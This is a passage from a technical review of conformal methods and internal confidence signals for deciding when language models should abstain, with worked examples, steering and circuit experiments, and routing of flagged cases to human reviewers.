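A conformal method uses labelled examples to choose a threshold that keeps a particular kind of error below a chosen rate on average. This guarantee holds even if the confidence score is poor, but it assumes exchangeability, meaning the labelled examples and future cases come from the same source, so their order carries no information. Conformal methods limit different kinds of error, and the difference matters a great deal for abstention.

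### Split conformal prediction

The basic version returns a set of possible answers and limits how often the right answer is missing from the set. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, review the standard procedure:

1. Set aside n labelled cases that played no part in training the model or designing the score. These are the calibration cases.
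2. Give each case a nonconformity score, which should be low when the right answer fits the model's prediction. A common choice is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer.
3. Choose a risk level α and sort the scores. The threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new question, score every possible answer and keep those at or below the threshold.

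With 99 calibration cases and a risk level of 10%, k is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.85. The set then contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives four options probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03, the set contains the first two. If it gives one option 0.95, the set contains only that option.

The guarantee follows from counting ranks. The new case brings the number of scores to 100, and under exchangeability its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The score is at or below the threshold if its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. Ties can only raise this probability. With only 8 calibration cases, k would be 9, but there is no ninth score, so the set would have to include every answer.

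In conformal prediction, "coverage" is the share of prediction sets that contain the right answer, and "miscoverage" is the share that don't. In selective classification, "coverage" instead means the share of inputs the model answers.

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new questions, but a developer has only one calibration set. With 99 calibration cases, the true share of prediction sets that contain the right answer typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points, and with 999 cases by about 1 point.

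### From a set of answers to abstention

A simple abstention rule is to answer when the prediction set contains exactly one answer and to abstain or escalate otherwise. A human reviewer could use a larger set as a shortlist.

The 90% guarantee doesn't carry over to the questions the system answers. Suppose 900 of 1,000 sets contain the right answer, and 600 of the sets contain one answer while 400 contain several. If 390 of the larger sets include the right answer, only 510 of the 600 single answers are right, and the selective risk is 15%.

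The rule limits the number of wrong answers among all questions. A single answer is wrong only when the set left out the right one, so the system gives on average at most 100 wrong answers per 1,000 questions. But if it answered only 200 of them, half of its answers could be wrong.

Conformal risk control limits the same quantity directly. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, describe its use for abstention: the loss is 1 if the system answers and is wrong, and 0 otherwise, including when it abstains. The method picks the loosest threshold for which

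(wrong answers given on the calibration cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 99 calibration cases and a 10% risk level, the system may give up to 9 wrong answers on those cases. The new case brings the total to 100, which allows 10 errors, and one of these is reserved in case the new answer is wrong.

Xu and colleagues argue that a limit on errors among the answered questions is more useful, since anyone can see whether the system answered. The guarantees differ most when the system answers few questions:

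| What the method limits to 10% | Wrong answers allowed if the system answers 200 of 1,000 questions |
|---|---|
| Sets that miss the right answer, among all questions | Up to 100 |
| Wrong answers given, among all questions | Up to 100 |
| Wrong answers given, among answered questions | Up to 20 |

### Limiting errors among the answers given

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, limit selective risk directly. For each candidate threshold, they count how many calibration questions the system would answer and how many of those answers would be wrong, then calculate an upper confidence bound that the true error rate is unlikely to exceed. They choose the threshold at which the system answers the most questions while this bound stays at or below the target. If no threshold qualifies, the method reports that the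 target is unattainable.

One of their bounds, based on Hoeffding's inequality, is

observed error rate + √(ln(1/γ) / (2m)),

where m is the number of answers given and γ is the accepted chance that the bound is too low. With 30 errors in 500 answers and γ = 0.05, the bound is 6% + 5.5%, or 11.5%, which fails a 10% target. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which uses the exact distribution of the number of errors, is about 8.1% and passes.

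A method that tests many thresholds may find one that passes by luck. The theorem therefore divides the accepted chance of failure, δ, by the number of thresholds. With probability at least 1 − δ, the method then selects either no threshold or one whose true selective risk is within the target. The experiments skip this division and instead test the thresholds in sequence. But sequential testing normally has to stop at the first failure, and the published algorithm continues, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the reported results.

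These experiments used semantic entropy, computed from ten sampled answers, as the score. The table shows results on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, with a 10% target and the Clopper–Pearson bound, averaged over 100 random splits of the data.

| Model | Error rate when answering everything | Selective risk | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 9.2% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 9.2% | 76.6% |
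| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 9.0% | 60.8% |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 7.1% | 13.2% |

The selective risk was within the target for all four models, but Vicuna-13B had to abstain on nearly seven in eight questions. For the weaker Vicuna-7B, which was wrong 41% of the time, the method found no threshold in 66 of the 100 splits.

Finding no threshold counts as a success in the theorem, so when thresholds are rarely found, the ones that are found can be less reliable. With a 5% target, a threshold was found for Vicuna-13B in only 14 splits, and its selective risk in those splits averaged 5.5%. A developer who keeps collecting new calibration sets until one yields a threshold would lose the guarantee.

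### Subgroups, shifted data and wrong labels

An average can hide a group for which the system does badly. Suppose 80% of questions are easy and 20% are hard. If the prediction sets contain the right answer for 98% of the easy questions but only 58% of the hard ones, the overall figure is still 90%.

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested selective risk control on multiple-choice questions. When they changed the mix of question groups, a single threshold exceeded the risk limit for some group in up to 47% of trials. To address this, they give each topic and difficulty level its own threshold, and fall back on a broader group's threshold when the specific one doesn't allow an answer.

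On ARC-Challenge, two of their three models then stayed within the limit for every group in all 500 trials, but the share of questions answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points compared with a single threshold. On the harder MMLU-Pro, one of the two models abstained on every question, and the other still slightly exceeded the limit.

Much of this loss comes from having fewer calibration cases per group. To certify a 10% risk limit with a 10% chance of failure, the Clopper–Pearson bound requires at least 22 answers, even if none is wrong. If five groups split that 10% chance of failure equally, each group requires at least 38.

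A shift in the data can break the guarantee. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, with models whose overall error rate exceeded the target. The selective risk was too high in 14 of 16 transfers. Adjusting the threshold after each marked answer didn't reduce the number of failures, though it helped when the data changed gradually. A monitor that received the correct label for every case approved none of the 16 transfers, which suggests that fresh labels can at least show when the system should stop answering.

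The guarantee also depends on correct calibration labels. Liu and colleagues studied models that turn a question into a database query. The usual test marks a query correct if it returns the same table as a reference query on one database, so it can accept a wrong query. For example, a query for employees over 60 returns the same table as one for employees aged 60 or more if nobody is exactly 60. With an error target of 10%, two experts judged that the models answered wrongly on 20.0% and 17.2% of all questions.

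The experts also disagreed with a stricter test, which compares the queries on several databases. They judged 15% to 18% of the answers it accepted to be wrong, but only about 37% of the answers it rejected to be wrong. Dong and Shinnou marked free-text answers by sentence similarity, so their guarantee on those questions likewise limits how often answers fail to match under that measure, not how often a human would judge them wrong.

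### Why the score still matters

A conformal method only sets a threshold on a score it is given, so it can't replace an internal signal. The score can come from the final output, the intermediate layers or both.

The coverage guarantee holds even if the nonconformity score is useless. With random scores and a 10% risk level, split conformal prediction keeps each of four options 90% of the time, so the sets contain the right answer at the guaranteed rate but average 3.6 options. With a limit on selective risk, a random score makes the model abstain on every question if its overall error rate exceeds the target, because no threshold lowers the error rate.

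Kotte gives a minimum for how much a system must abstain even with a perfect score. If the overall error rate is μ and the target is α, the system has to abstain on at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of its inputs. For a model that gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong and has a 10% target, the minimum is 22%. A perfect score would withhold 222 wrong answers and leave 78 errors among 778. When each answer is simply right or wrong, any further abstention comes from errors in the score's ranking, apart from the safety margin for limited calibration data.

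A poor ranking means the model can answer far fewer questions at the same selective risk. The table shows how many questions the same model could answer at a selective risk of 10%, assuming normally distributed scores and a negligible safety margin.

| AUROC of the score | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | None |
| 0.65 | 3% |
| 0.75 | 27% |
| 0.80 | 43% |
| 0.90 | 66% |
| 1.00 | 78% |

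The median correlation between settling depth and error in Kim, Yoo and Oh's study corresponds to an AUROC of 0.65, so settling depth alone would let the system answer almost nothing under this target. But modest gains from internal signals can matter more here than when the system escalates a fixed number of questions. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the hidden vector raised AUROC from 0.769 to 0.808, which under the same assumptions would raise the share of questions answered from 33% to 45%.

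Real gains may be smaller. Kotte used logistic regression to combine several output scores, which raised AUROC slightly but didn't increase the number of model and task combinations the method could certify. Meeting a strict target depends mostly on how well the score ranks the most confident answers, while AUROC averages over the whole ranking.

A developer who trains a detector on labelled answers has to calibrate the threshold on different labelled answers. Otherwise the detector will look better on the calibration cases than on new cases, and the guarantee will fail. Kotte proves that a learned score keeps the guarantee if the developer fits it on data separate from the calibration data.

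### Layer readings inside a conformal method

In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) test an internal score in split conformal prediction. Their method, Layerwise CP, first samples 10 to 50 answers to each question. For each answer, it then computes layerwise usable information, which measures how much the question helps the model predict the answer, summed over all layers. Kim, Lamb and colleagues used layerwise usable information to measure how much a passage helps a model predict a question.

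The method rescales these values so that the lowest among a question's samples becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It then averages them over the samples that gave the same answer. The final score is

score = ½ × average rescaled information + ½ × share of samples giving this answer,

and the nonconformity score is 1 minus this. Half of the score is therefore answer frequency, which is an output signal. If none of a calibration question's samples is right, its nonconformity score is infinite, so the method counts the failure instead of discarding the question.

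The main test used MMLU-Pro, with calibration questions from one subject and test questions from another. The baseline was SConU-Pro, a conformal method that uses output signals. Averaged over five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, miscoverage (the share of answer sets that omit the right answer) fell from the baseline's 0.144 to 0.119, and the average set size fell from 2.17 to 1.80. Both improved for every model.

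The gains were smaller when calibration and test questions came from the same source. On medical exam questions, the average set size fell from 1.70 to 1.63 for one model and from 1.64 to 1.58 for another. On conversational questions, the sets were clearly smaller but omitted the right answer slightly more often, with miscoverage rising from 0.223 to 0.226 for Qwen2.5-7B.

Wang and colleagues found that this score did better in practice when the subject changed, but they don't claim that the guarantee holds under such a change. A miscoverage of 0.119 would still exceed a 10% limit.

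The average set size also doesn't show how often a system could answer. An average of 1.80 could mean that 20% of sets contain one answer and 80% contain two, or that 73% contain one and 27% contain four. A rule that answers only when the set contains one answer would answer 20% of questions in the first case and 73% in the second.

The rescaling also limits how much the internal half of the score can help with abstention. In the multiple-choice tests, each sample was a single token, so all samples of the same option should have the same information value. If the samples contain two options, rescaling gives one a 1 and the other a 0, however close the original values were. An option sampled once in 20 could then score 0.525, while the option sampled 19 times scored 0.475.

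If all 20 samples agree, the highest and lowest values are equal. Taken literally, the published formula then gives a rescaled value of 0 and a final score of only 0.5. Rescaling within each question may help rank answers to that question, but it removes information about which questions are hard for the model. Developers choosing when a model should abstain would probably do better to test the unscaled values as well.

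### Abstention based on the geometry of updates

Xu and colleagues designed their method specifically for abstention. They apply the conformal threshold to an uncertainty score for the model's own answer. With 99 calibration cases and a desired answering rate of 90%, the system answers when a new score is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score. This guarantees the share of questions answered without requiring labels, but it doesn't by itself limit errors.

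They then use labels to derive a lower bound on the share of given answers that are right:

[(1 − β) / (1 − α + 1/(n + 1))] × (c / n),

where 1 − α is the desired answering rate, c is the number of right answers among the n calibration cases, and 1 − β is a lower bound on the share of right answers that the system keeps. Suppose there are 999 calibration cases, 600 of them right, and the system is to answer half of all questions. If 420 of the 500 most confident answers are right, then 1 − β is 420/601 and the bound is about 83.8%.

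This is almost exactly the 84% observed on the calibration cases, so the bound makes almost no allowance for chance. The derivation treats the calibration accuracy, c/n, as the model's true accuracy, although it is only an estimate. With the same data and γ = 0.05, a Clopper–Pearson bound would guarantee only about 81%. In Xu and colleagues' test on simple factual questions, the results exceeded the bounds across a wide range of thresholds, but the correctness bound is still best read as an estimate.

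The score is based on how feed-forward updates change a token's vector, because Xu and colleagues expect answers to be more reliable when stored knowledge shapes them. At each layer, they measure how much the updates contribute to the vector and how far the vector turns. Turning matters because a large enough turn can change the top token, while stretching the vector leaves the order of the next-token logits unchanged. They also measure the angles between the vector and two average vectors, one for questions the model answered correctly and one for questions it answered incorrectly.

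For each token, the method computes the Mahalanobis distance from these measurements to those of right answers and to those of wrong answers. A set of decision trees combines the two distances with the token's probability to produce an adjusted probability. The method then uses the adjusted probabilities to compute perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens. Higher perplexity means less confidence.

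The table shows AUROCs for Gemma-3-4B. The middle column gives the best of seven other scores, including semantic entropy and scores based on attention or hidden vectors.

| Dataset | Ordinary perplexity | Best other score | Geometry score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Simple Questions | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| SciQ | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
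| GSM8K | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

With the geometry score, an average of 75% of the answers given across the six datasets were right, the highest share of any score tested. The advantage was smaller for some other combinations of model and dataset. With Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, for example, the geometry score reached 0.78 and ordinary perplexity reached 0.77.

The geometry score also used far more labelled data, since the researchers used half of each dataset to compute the averages and another 30% to train the decision trees. They also trained a classifier on most of the other scores, which sometimes raised the AUROC and sometimes lowered it, and the geometry score still did best. But each of those scores is a single number, so a classifier had little to learn from. A harder test would compare the method with a detector trained on many output features or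 on the raw hidden vectors.

### Prediction sets that shrink from exit to exit

An early-exit network could produce a prediction set at every exit and answer as soon as the set contains only one option. But if a developer calibrates each exit separately, an option excluded at one exit can reappear at a later one. A system that had already answered would then have ruled out that option too soon.

Keeping only the options that have appeared in every set so far prevents this but weakens the guarantee. Suppose each of five exits produces a set that contains the right answer 95% of the time. If the exits miss independently, all five sets contain it only 77% of the time. Real exits tend to make the same mistakes, so the loss is usually smaller.

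*Early-Exit Neural Networks with Nested Prediction Sets* (Jazbec, Forré and colleagues, 2023) uses a different statistical tool, the anytime-valid confidence sequence, which is meant to hold at all exits at once. At each exit, the method takes an option's average probability over many plausible versions of the exit's classifier and divides it by the option's probability under one randomly drawn version. It multiplies these ratios across exits and permanently drops the option when the product exceeds 1/α, which is 20 at a 5% risk level. For example, if an option has an average probability of 0.3 and a probability of 0.1 under the drawn version at one exit, then 0.4 and 0.05 at the next, the ratios are 3 and 8. Their product is 24, so the method drops the option.

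In the ideal version, the product for the right answer starts at 1 and has no tendency to rise, so the probability that it ever exceeds 20 is at most 5%. But this requires the random classifier to have already learned from the new case's true label, which is unknown. Jazbec and colleagues instead use a classifier fitted only to the training data, so the guarantee is approximate and gets worse when the new case is unlike that data.

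On three photograph datasets, the prediction sets never regained an option once it had been removed, and they contained the right answer more reliably than intersections of separately calibrated sets. However, they were up to about twice as large as the sets from the standard methods.

The approach may also help detect unfamiliar inputs. In tests on artificial data, where the network predicted a number, the range of possible values often became empty for inputs far from the training data, and a system could escalate these cases. But the range may be narrow for several exits before it becomes empty, which looks like high confidence. For inputs in a gap between two groups of training examples, the ranges were narrower than for familiar inputs, so a narrow range is not always a safe reason to answer.

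### Exit thresholds for misleading context

Text in a prompt can make a model's answers worse, for example when a user supplies wrongly labelled examples. In *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) use early exit to limit the damage. Their system exits at the first layer whose highest probability reaches a threshold. If no layer does, it answers the question without the context.

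The loss is the error with the context minus the error without it, so it is 1 if the context makes a right answer wrong, −1 if it makes a wrong answer right, and 0 otherwise. The threshold is chosen on a calibration set so that the average loss stays below a limit with high probability.

The usual statistical test requires losses between 0 and 1, and earlier work counted every negative loss as 0. Wynn and colleagues instead shift and rescale both the losses and the limit. Suppose that, out of 100 answers, the context makes 8 right answers wrong and corrects 6 wrong ones. The average loss is 0.02, but it would be 0.08 if the corrections counted as 0. With a limit of 0.05, the old method would reject a threshold that the new one could accept, given enough calibration data.

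The average loss stayed within the limit on eight classification tasks with four Llama models and on reading-comprehension questions with T5. With a limit of 0.05, the system used 53% fewer layers on the classification tasks than with the old treatment of negative losses.

The limit applies only to the harm the context adds. If the model is wrong 40% of the time without the context, a limit of 0.05 allows an error rate of 45% with the context. Helpful contexts can also offset harmful ones. If half the contexts raise the error rate by 30 points and the other half lower it by 30, the average loss is zero. Wynn and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives no strong guarantee for the worst prompts.

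A developer could adapt the system to escalate whenever no layer reaches the confidence threshold, but the reading-comprehension results suggest that this would catch few misleading passages. At the chosen thresholds, the system discarded the context for 3.0% of the questions with misleading passages and 0.9% of those with helpful ones. When it discarded a misleading passage, the answer without the passage was better than the early-exit answer 71% of the time. Wynn and colleagues also had to block exits in the first half of the layers, because the early layers often gave wrong answers with high confidence. An escalation rule would need its own threshold, calibrated to limit errors among the answers given.

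## Intervention experiments on whether models act on internal confidence

A conformal method works with any score, including one that doesn't affect the model's behaviour. When a language model replies "I don't know" without an external gate, the process that produced the reply may not use the signal that a detector reads. For example, a detector might predict these replies from rare names in the questions, while the model declines because of how its instructions are worded. Researchers can test whether the model uses the signal by changing it while the model runs and checking whether the model then abstains more or less often. The result matters most to developers who want to adjust a model's own abstention instead of adding an external gate.

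### Activation steering

Activation steering adds a chosen direction to a layer's vectors while the model runs and leaves its weights unchanged. As *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the direction usually comes from the difference in activations between two contrasting sets of inputs:

h′ = h + a · (average vector for one set − average vector for the other),

where h is the original vector and a is the strength of the push. Suppose a layer's vectors average (3, 1) on questions the model answers with high confidence and (1, 2) on questions it answers with low confidence. The direction is then (2, −1), and adding half of it changes the vector (2, 2) to (3, 1.5). A negative strength pushes towards low confidence. If the abstention rate changes, the direction can affect the decision, although the model may not normally rely on it.

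### Predicting abstention from earlier confidence

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested four models on 1,000 four-option factual questions. In the first phase, the models had to choose an option, and the researchers recorded its probability after temperature scaling as the model's confidence. In the second phase, they added a fifth option for abstaining and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. Recording confidence first meant the option to abstain could not influence it.

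For GPT-4o, the fitted relationship was

probability of abstaining = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = 2.746 − 4.871 × confidence,

which gives a 69% chance of abstaining at a confidence of 0.4 and 24% at 0.8. When the researchers added other predictors, confidence had a standardised effect of 0.99. This was about ten times the effect of question difficulty, of how closely Wikipedia text matched the question, or of any feature of the question's wording. But confidence alone gave a pseudo-R² of only 0.106, on a scale where 0 means no improvement over a constant guess, so it left most of the variation unexplained.

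The researchers also asked each model to rate its confidence in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

| Model | Accuracy with no abstention option | Abstention rate | AUROC for errors, output confidence | AUROC for errors, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 0.68 | 0.56 |
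| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

In all four models, stated confidence predicted correctness less well than output confidence did, but adding it to output confidence still improved the prediction of abstention. The researchers excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions, so these results describe models that abstain fairly readily.

GPT-4o withheld more than half of its answers, but not very selectively. Its accuracy rose only from 63.7% to 69.1% when counting just the answers it gave. Withholding the same share of answers, starting with those with the lowest output confidence, would have raised accuracy to about 82%, assuming normally distributed confidence scores and an AUROC of 0.75.

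### Steering confidence and changing the threshold

Steering requires access to a model's activations, so Kumaran and colleagues steered only Gemma 3 27B. They selected 25 correct answers for which the best option was far more probable than abstaining, and 25 for which its lead was small or absent. They used the difference between the two sets' average activation vectors as the steering direction. On 500 new questions, the model abstained 66.5% of the time under the strongest steering towards low confidence, about 28% with no steering, and 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence. Accuracy among the answers it gave changed much less, from 59.2% under the strongest low-confidence steering to 53.7% under the strongest high-confidence steering.

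The researchers estimate that 67% of the effect came from a change in confidence and 26% from a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. The 67% is partly a result of how they measured confidence, because their measure includes the probability of the abstention option, and the model abstains when that option is the most probable. The steering direction also came from runs in which the model could already abstain, so steering may have made the model more or less likely to abstain without changing its confidence in its answer.

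Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, avoided this problem with the steering direction by recording activations from Gemma 4 31B before any mention of abstention. He computed one direction from stated confidence and another from output confidence, then removed the part they shared. Steering towards low stated confidence still increased abstention. Steering towards high stated confidence had less effect, possibly because the model abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering. This is better evidence that a confidence signal can influence the decision to abstain, but both steering experiments tested Gemma models on multiple-choice questions without written-out reasoning.

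In another phase, Kumaran and colleagues told each model in the prompt to answer only if its confidence exceeded a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. In GPT-4o, the instructed threshold and the confidence recorded in the first phase had similar standardised effects on abstention, 1.03 and 1.09.

No model followed the rule exactly. A model with 80% confidence should be equally likely to answer or abstain when the instructed threshold is 80%. The fitted threshold at which this happened was 76% for DeepSeek, 67% for Qwen, 54% for Gemma and 46% for GPT-4o, so all four were too cautious at that level of confidence. Gemma also hardly responded to the original instruction, so the researchers had to choose a better one from 20 paraphrases. A developer therefore can't put the threshold from Chow's rule in a prompt and assume that the model will apply it.

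### Internal signals that predict the decision better than correctness

Kumaran and colleagues also examined Gemma 3 27B's hidden vectors from just before it answered in the first phase. Output confidence and stated confidence together predicted later abstention with an AUROC of 0.72. After the researchers controlled for both, the hidden vectors still predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.77. But they predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly worse than output confidence.

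Kumaran found a larger gap in Gemma 4 31B just after it had answered. A classifier trained on the hidden vectors reached an AUROC of 0.94 when predicting whether the model would later withhold the answer, while one trained to predict correctness reached 0.66. The two classifiers' directions were almost exactly at right angles. Stated confidence showed a similar gap in most tests of eight models, four of which wrote out their reasoning.

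A detector that accurately predicts when a model abstains may therefore be poor at detecting the model's errors. Developers who want to catch errors should train the detector on whether answers were right or wrong, because one trained on the model's past abstentions would learn to repeat the model's mistakes about when to abstain.

### Components that affect whether a model answers

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a network behind the decision to answer or decline. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three datasets, each with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. For each question, they computed a margin: the highest logit among tokens that could begin an answer minus the highest logit among 17 tokens that begin a refusal, such as "Unfortunately" or "Unknown". When the margin is positive, the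 model starts to answer. The sign of the margin matched whether the full response answered or declined 97.6% of the time.

The researchers located the relevant components in three steps:

1. They selected about 80 attention heads and feed-forward parts in each model whose contributions to the margin differed most between answerable and unanswerable questions.
2. They multiplied each component's output by an adjustable number between 0 and 1, and trained these multipliers to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
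3. They continued the training twice, once with pressure to move every multiplier towards 1 and once with pressure towards 0.

Nguyen and colleagues labelled a component "commitment-promoting" if its multiplier stayed high under pressure towards 0, and "abstention-promoting" if it stayed low under pressure towards 1. Together these components made up a median of 5.2% of each model's heads and feed-forward parts. The commitment-promoting ones tended to be in earlier layers, so the researchers suggest that models answer unanswerable questions because the push to abstain comes too late and is too weak.

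The effects of removing components only partly fit these labels. Removing the abstention-promoting components changed 17.1% of all decisions from abstaining to answering and 7.8% from answering to abstaining, but changes to abstaining were more common in four of the ten models. Removing the commitment-promoting components changed 31.7% of decisions to answering and only 3.4% to abstaining, the opposite of the expected effect. It also lowered the margin's AUROC for separating answerable from unanswerable questions by 0.17, compared with 0.07 when the researchers removed the same number of random components. The commitment-promoting components therefore seem to help the model tell the two kinds of question apart.

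Tripling the components' outputs had the expected effects on average:

| Outputs tripled | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Commitment-promoting | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Abstention-promoting | 41.5% | 19.7% |

The overall error rate is about 31% in every row. The intervention exchanged one kind of error for the other, much as moving a threshold would.

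Measuring the components worked better than amplifying them. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network on the components' contributions to the margin and used it to decide when to abstain. It declined only 12.7% of answerable questions. The table compares its results with those of seven baselines, averaged over the ten models and three datasets.

| Method | What it uses | AUROC | Accuracy of the decision |
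|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit policy | Contributions of the located components | 0.86 | 81% |
| HaMI | Trained detector on hidden vectors | 0.84 | 79% |
| Zero threshold | The model's own margin | 0.78 | 69% |
| HaloScope | Patterns in hidden vectors from unlabelled answers | 0.71 | 67% |
| Multi-LLM | Feedback from other models | 0.67 | 67% |
| MERA | Error estimates from hidden vectors | 0.63 | 61% |
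| Semantic entropy | Ten sampled answers | 0.53 | 55% |
| INSIDE | Hidden vectors of ten sampled answers | 0.51 | 56% |

The same kind of network trained on components outside the circuit had an AUROC of 0.76, so the choice of components mattered. The policy had only a small advantage over HaMI, the most similar method, which also learns from labelled internal states. On two datasets not used to train either method, the policy was more accurate than HaMI in 19 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. One reason to expect the low score for semantic entropy is that it treats consistent responses as certainty, even when the model declines every time.

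The baselines did not include a classifier that read only the question's words. Wagner's word-based classifier did well on SelfAware, one of the two unseen datasets, so wording may account for some of the policy's success. The study also leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions, the errors that most abstention systems have to catch.

### Strong pushes and side effects

A large enough push can change a model's behaviour through a signal it hardly uses. Che and Li (2026) examined a feature in Gemma 2 2B that responds to unfamiliar names in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*. Pushing the feature far beyond its usual range strongly increased abstention, but setting it to values that occur on ordinary questions barely changed anything. The same kind of test did find an effect for a direction linked to refusing instructions, so it can detect signals that affect behaviour. This objection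 is less serious for Kumaran and colleagues' study because their pushes were at most about 6% of the length of the model's vectors, though a push that is small compared with the whole vector can still be large along one direction.

Steering can also make a model decline questions it should answer. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025), steering strongly towards "unanswerable" raised the abstention rate to 96.8% on unanswerable questions and 95.2% on answerable ones. Steering equally strongly in the opposite direction lowered the rates to 19.4% and 2.0%.

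The errors that steering catches may be easier to find by other means. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) steered three models towards "unknown" on factual questions. Abstention rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the model gave the same wrong answer in at most two of five samples, but by only 2 to 5 points where it did so in at least four. Comparing several samples would already flag most of the inconsistent errors.

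Sadeghi and Becker then steered only the questions that a detector had flagged. They aimed to keep at least 80% of the extra abstention on inconsistent errors and to at least halve abstention on questions the model had answered correctly. The method met both targets on only one of the three models. In separate tests on truthfulness and sentiment, the direction that best detected a concept was not the one that best steered it, so a good detector's weights don't necessarily make a good steering direction.

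Steering may also change behaviour unrelated to abstention. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering one behaviour affected others, across 67 behaviours in three models. Side effects were common, and steering one behaviour often changed another without the reverse being true. The researchers could predict many of these effects, but a developer would still have to retest a steered model on its other tasks.

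### An external gate or built-in abstention

An external gate leaves the model unchanged, so a developer can adjust the gate's threshold without retraining. But a gate that uses an internal signal needs access to the model's layers, and it usually needs labelled answers too.

The alternative is to train, steer or prompt the model to decline on its own. The model can then explain what information is missing or ask what the user meant. Training and prompting allow this even if the developer who deploys the model sees only text. But the model's decisions to decline may not closely follow its probability of error. Kumaran suggests that current training may reward caution without linking it closely to correctness. Prompting has a similar weakness. In *Dr. No* (2026), telling a vision-language model not to guess made it much better at declining unanswerable questions about images, but its accuracy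 on answerable ones collapsed.

The evidence favours an external gate for keeping errors below a chosen rate. GPT-4o's own abstentions were much less selective than a gate on its output confidence would probably have been, and Nguyen and colleagues got better decisions by reading components than by amplifying them. A system can also let the gate decide when to withhold an answer and have the model write the explanation. If the model can also decline by itself, the developer should calibrate the gate on the remaining answers, because the model's abstentions change the mix of right and wrong answers that reach the gate.

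## Trials of routing to search, a stronger model or a human

The usefulness of an external gate depends on what the system does with the cases it holds back. The system might search for documents, or send the cases to a larger model or a human reviewer. Each option takes time or money and can still give a wrong answer, so a detector with a good AUROC can be a poor basis for routing.

### How much work a detector creates

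Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases and gets 10% of them wrong. Its detector flags 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. Reviewers then receive 1,500 cases, of which 600 (40%) are wrong. The system answers the other 8,500 cases itself and makes 400 errors, an error rate of 4.7%.

With the same detection rates, the result depends heavily on how often the model is wrong:

| Model's error rate | Cases sent to review | Share of reviewed cases that are wrong | Error rate among cases answered |
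|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,100 | 11% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 1,500 | 40% | 4.7% |
| 30% | 2,500 | 72% | 16.0% |

A better model therefore reduces reviewers' work by less than it reduces errors. When the error rate falls from 10% to 2%, the review queue shrinks by only about a quarter, because most of the answers in it are now correct.

Reviewers may also be able to handle only a fixed number of cases. In the next table, they receive the most suspicious cases up to that number. The error rate is still 10%, and scores are assumed to be normally distributed.

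| Review capacity | Errors in the queue | Error rate among cases answered |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 310 | 7.3% |
| 1,500 | 600 | 4.7% |
| 3,000 | 800 | 2.9% |

Reviewers would find only 200 more errors if their capacity doubled from 1,500 cases to 3,000. The order of the queue matters a lot when they can review only 500. They would find 310 errors by following the queue, but about 200 by picking 500 of the 1,500 flagged cases at random.

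### Reviewers make mistakes too

Suppose the reviewers of the 1,500 cases approve a quarter of the wrong answers and replace 2% of the right answers with wrong ones. They would leave 150 errors and add 18. Together with the 400 errors the detector missed, that makes 568 errors in 10,000 cases, or 5.7%, compared with 4.0% if the reviewers were perfect.

One likely cause of such mistakes is over-reliance, where a reviewer accepts the model's answer without checking it properly. Over-reliance is hard to notice when errors are rare. In the 2% row of the first table, a reviewer who approved everything would be right 89% of the time while catching no errors. A developer can measure the problem by adding cases with known wrong answers to the queue.

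None of the routing experiments described here had human reviewers decide the flagged cases, so the reviewer error rates above are assumptions. A developer would have to measure the reviewers and the detector together before relying on either.

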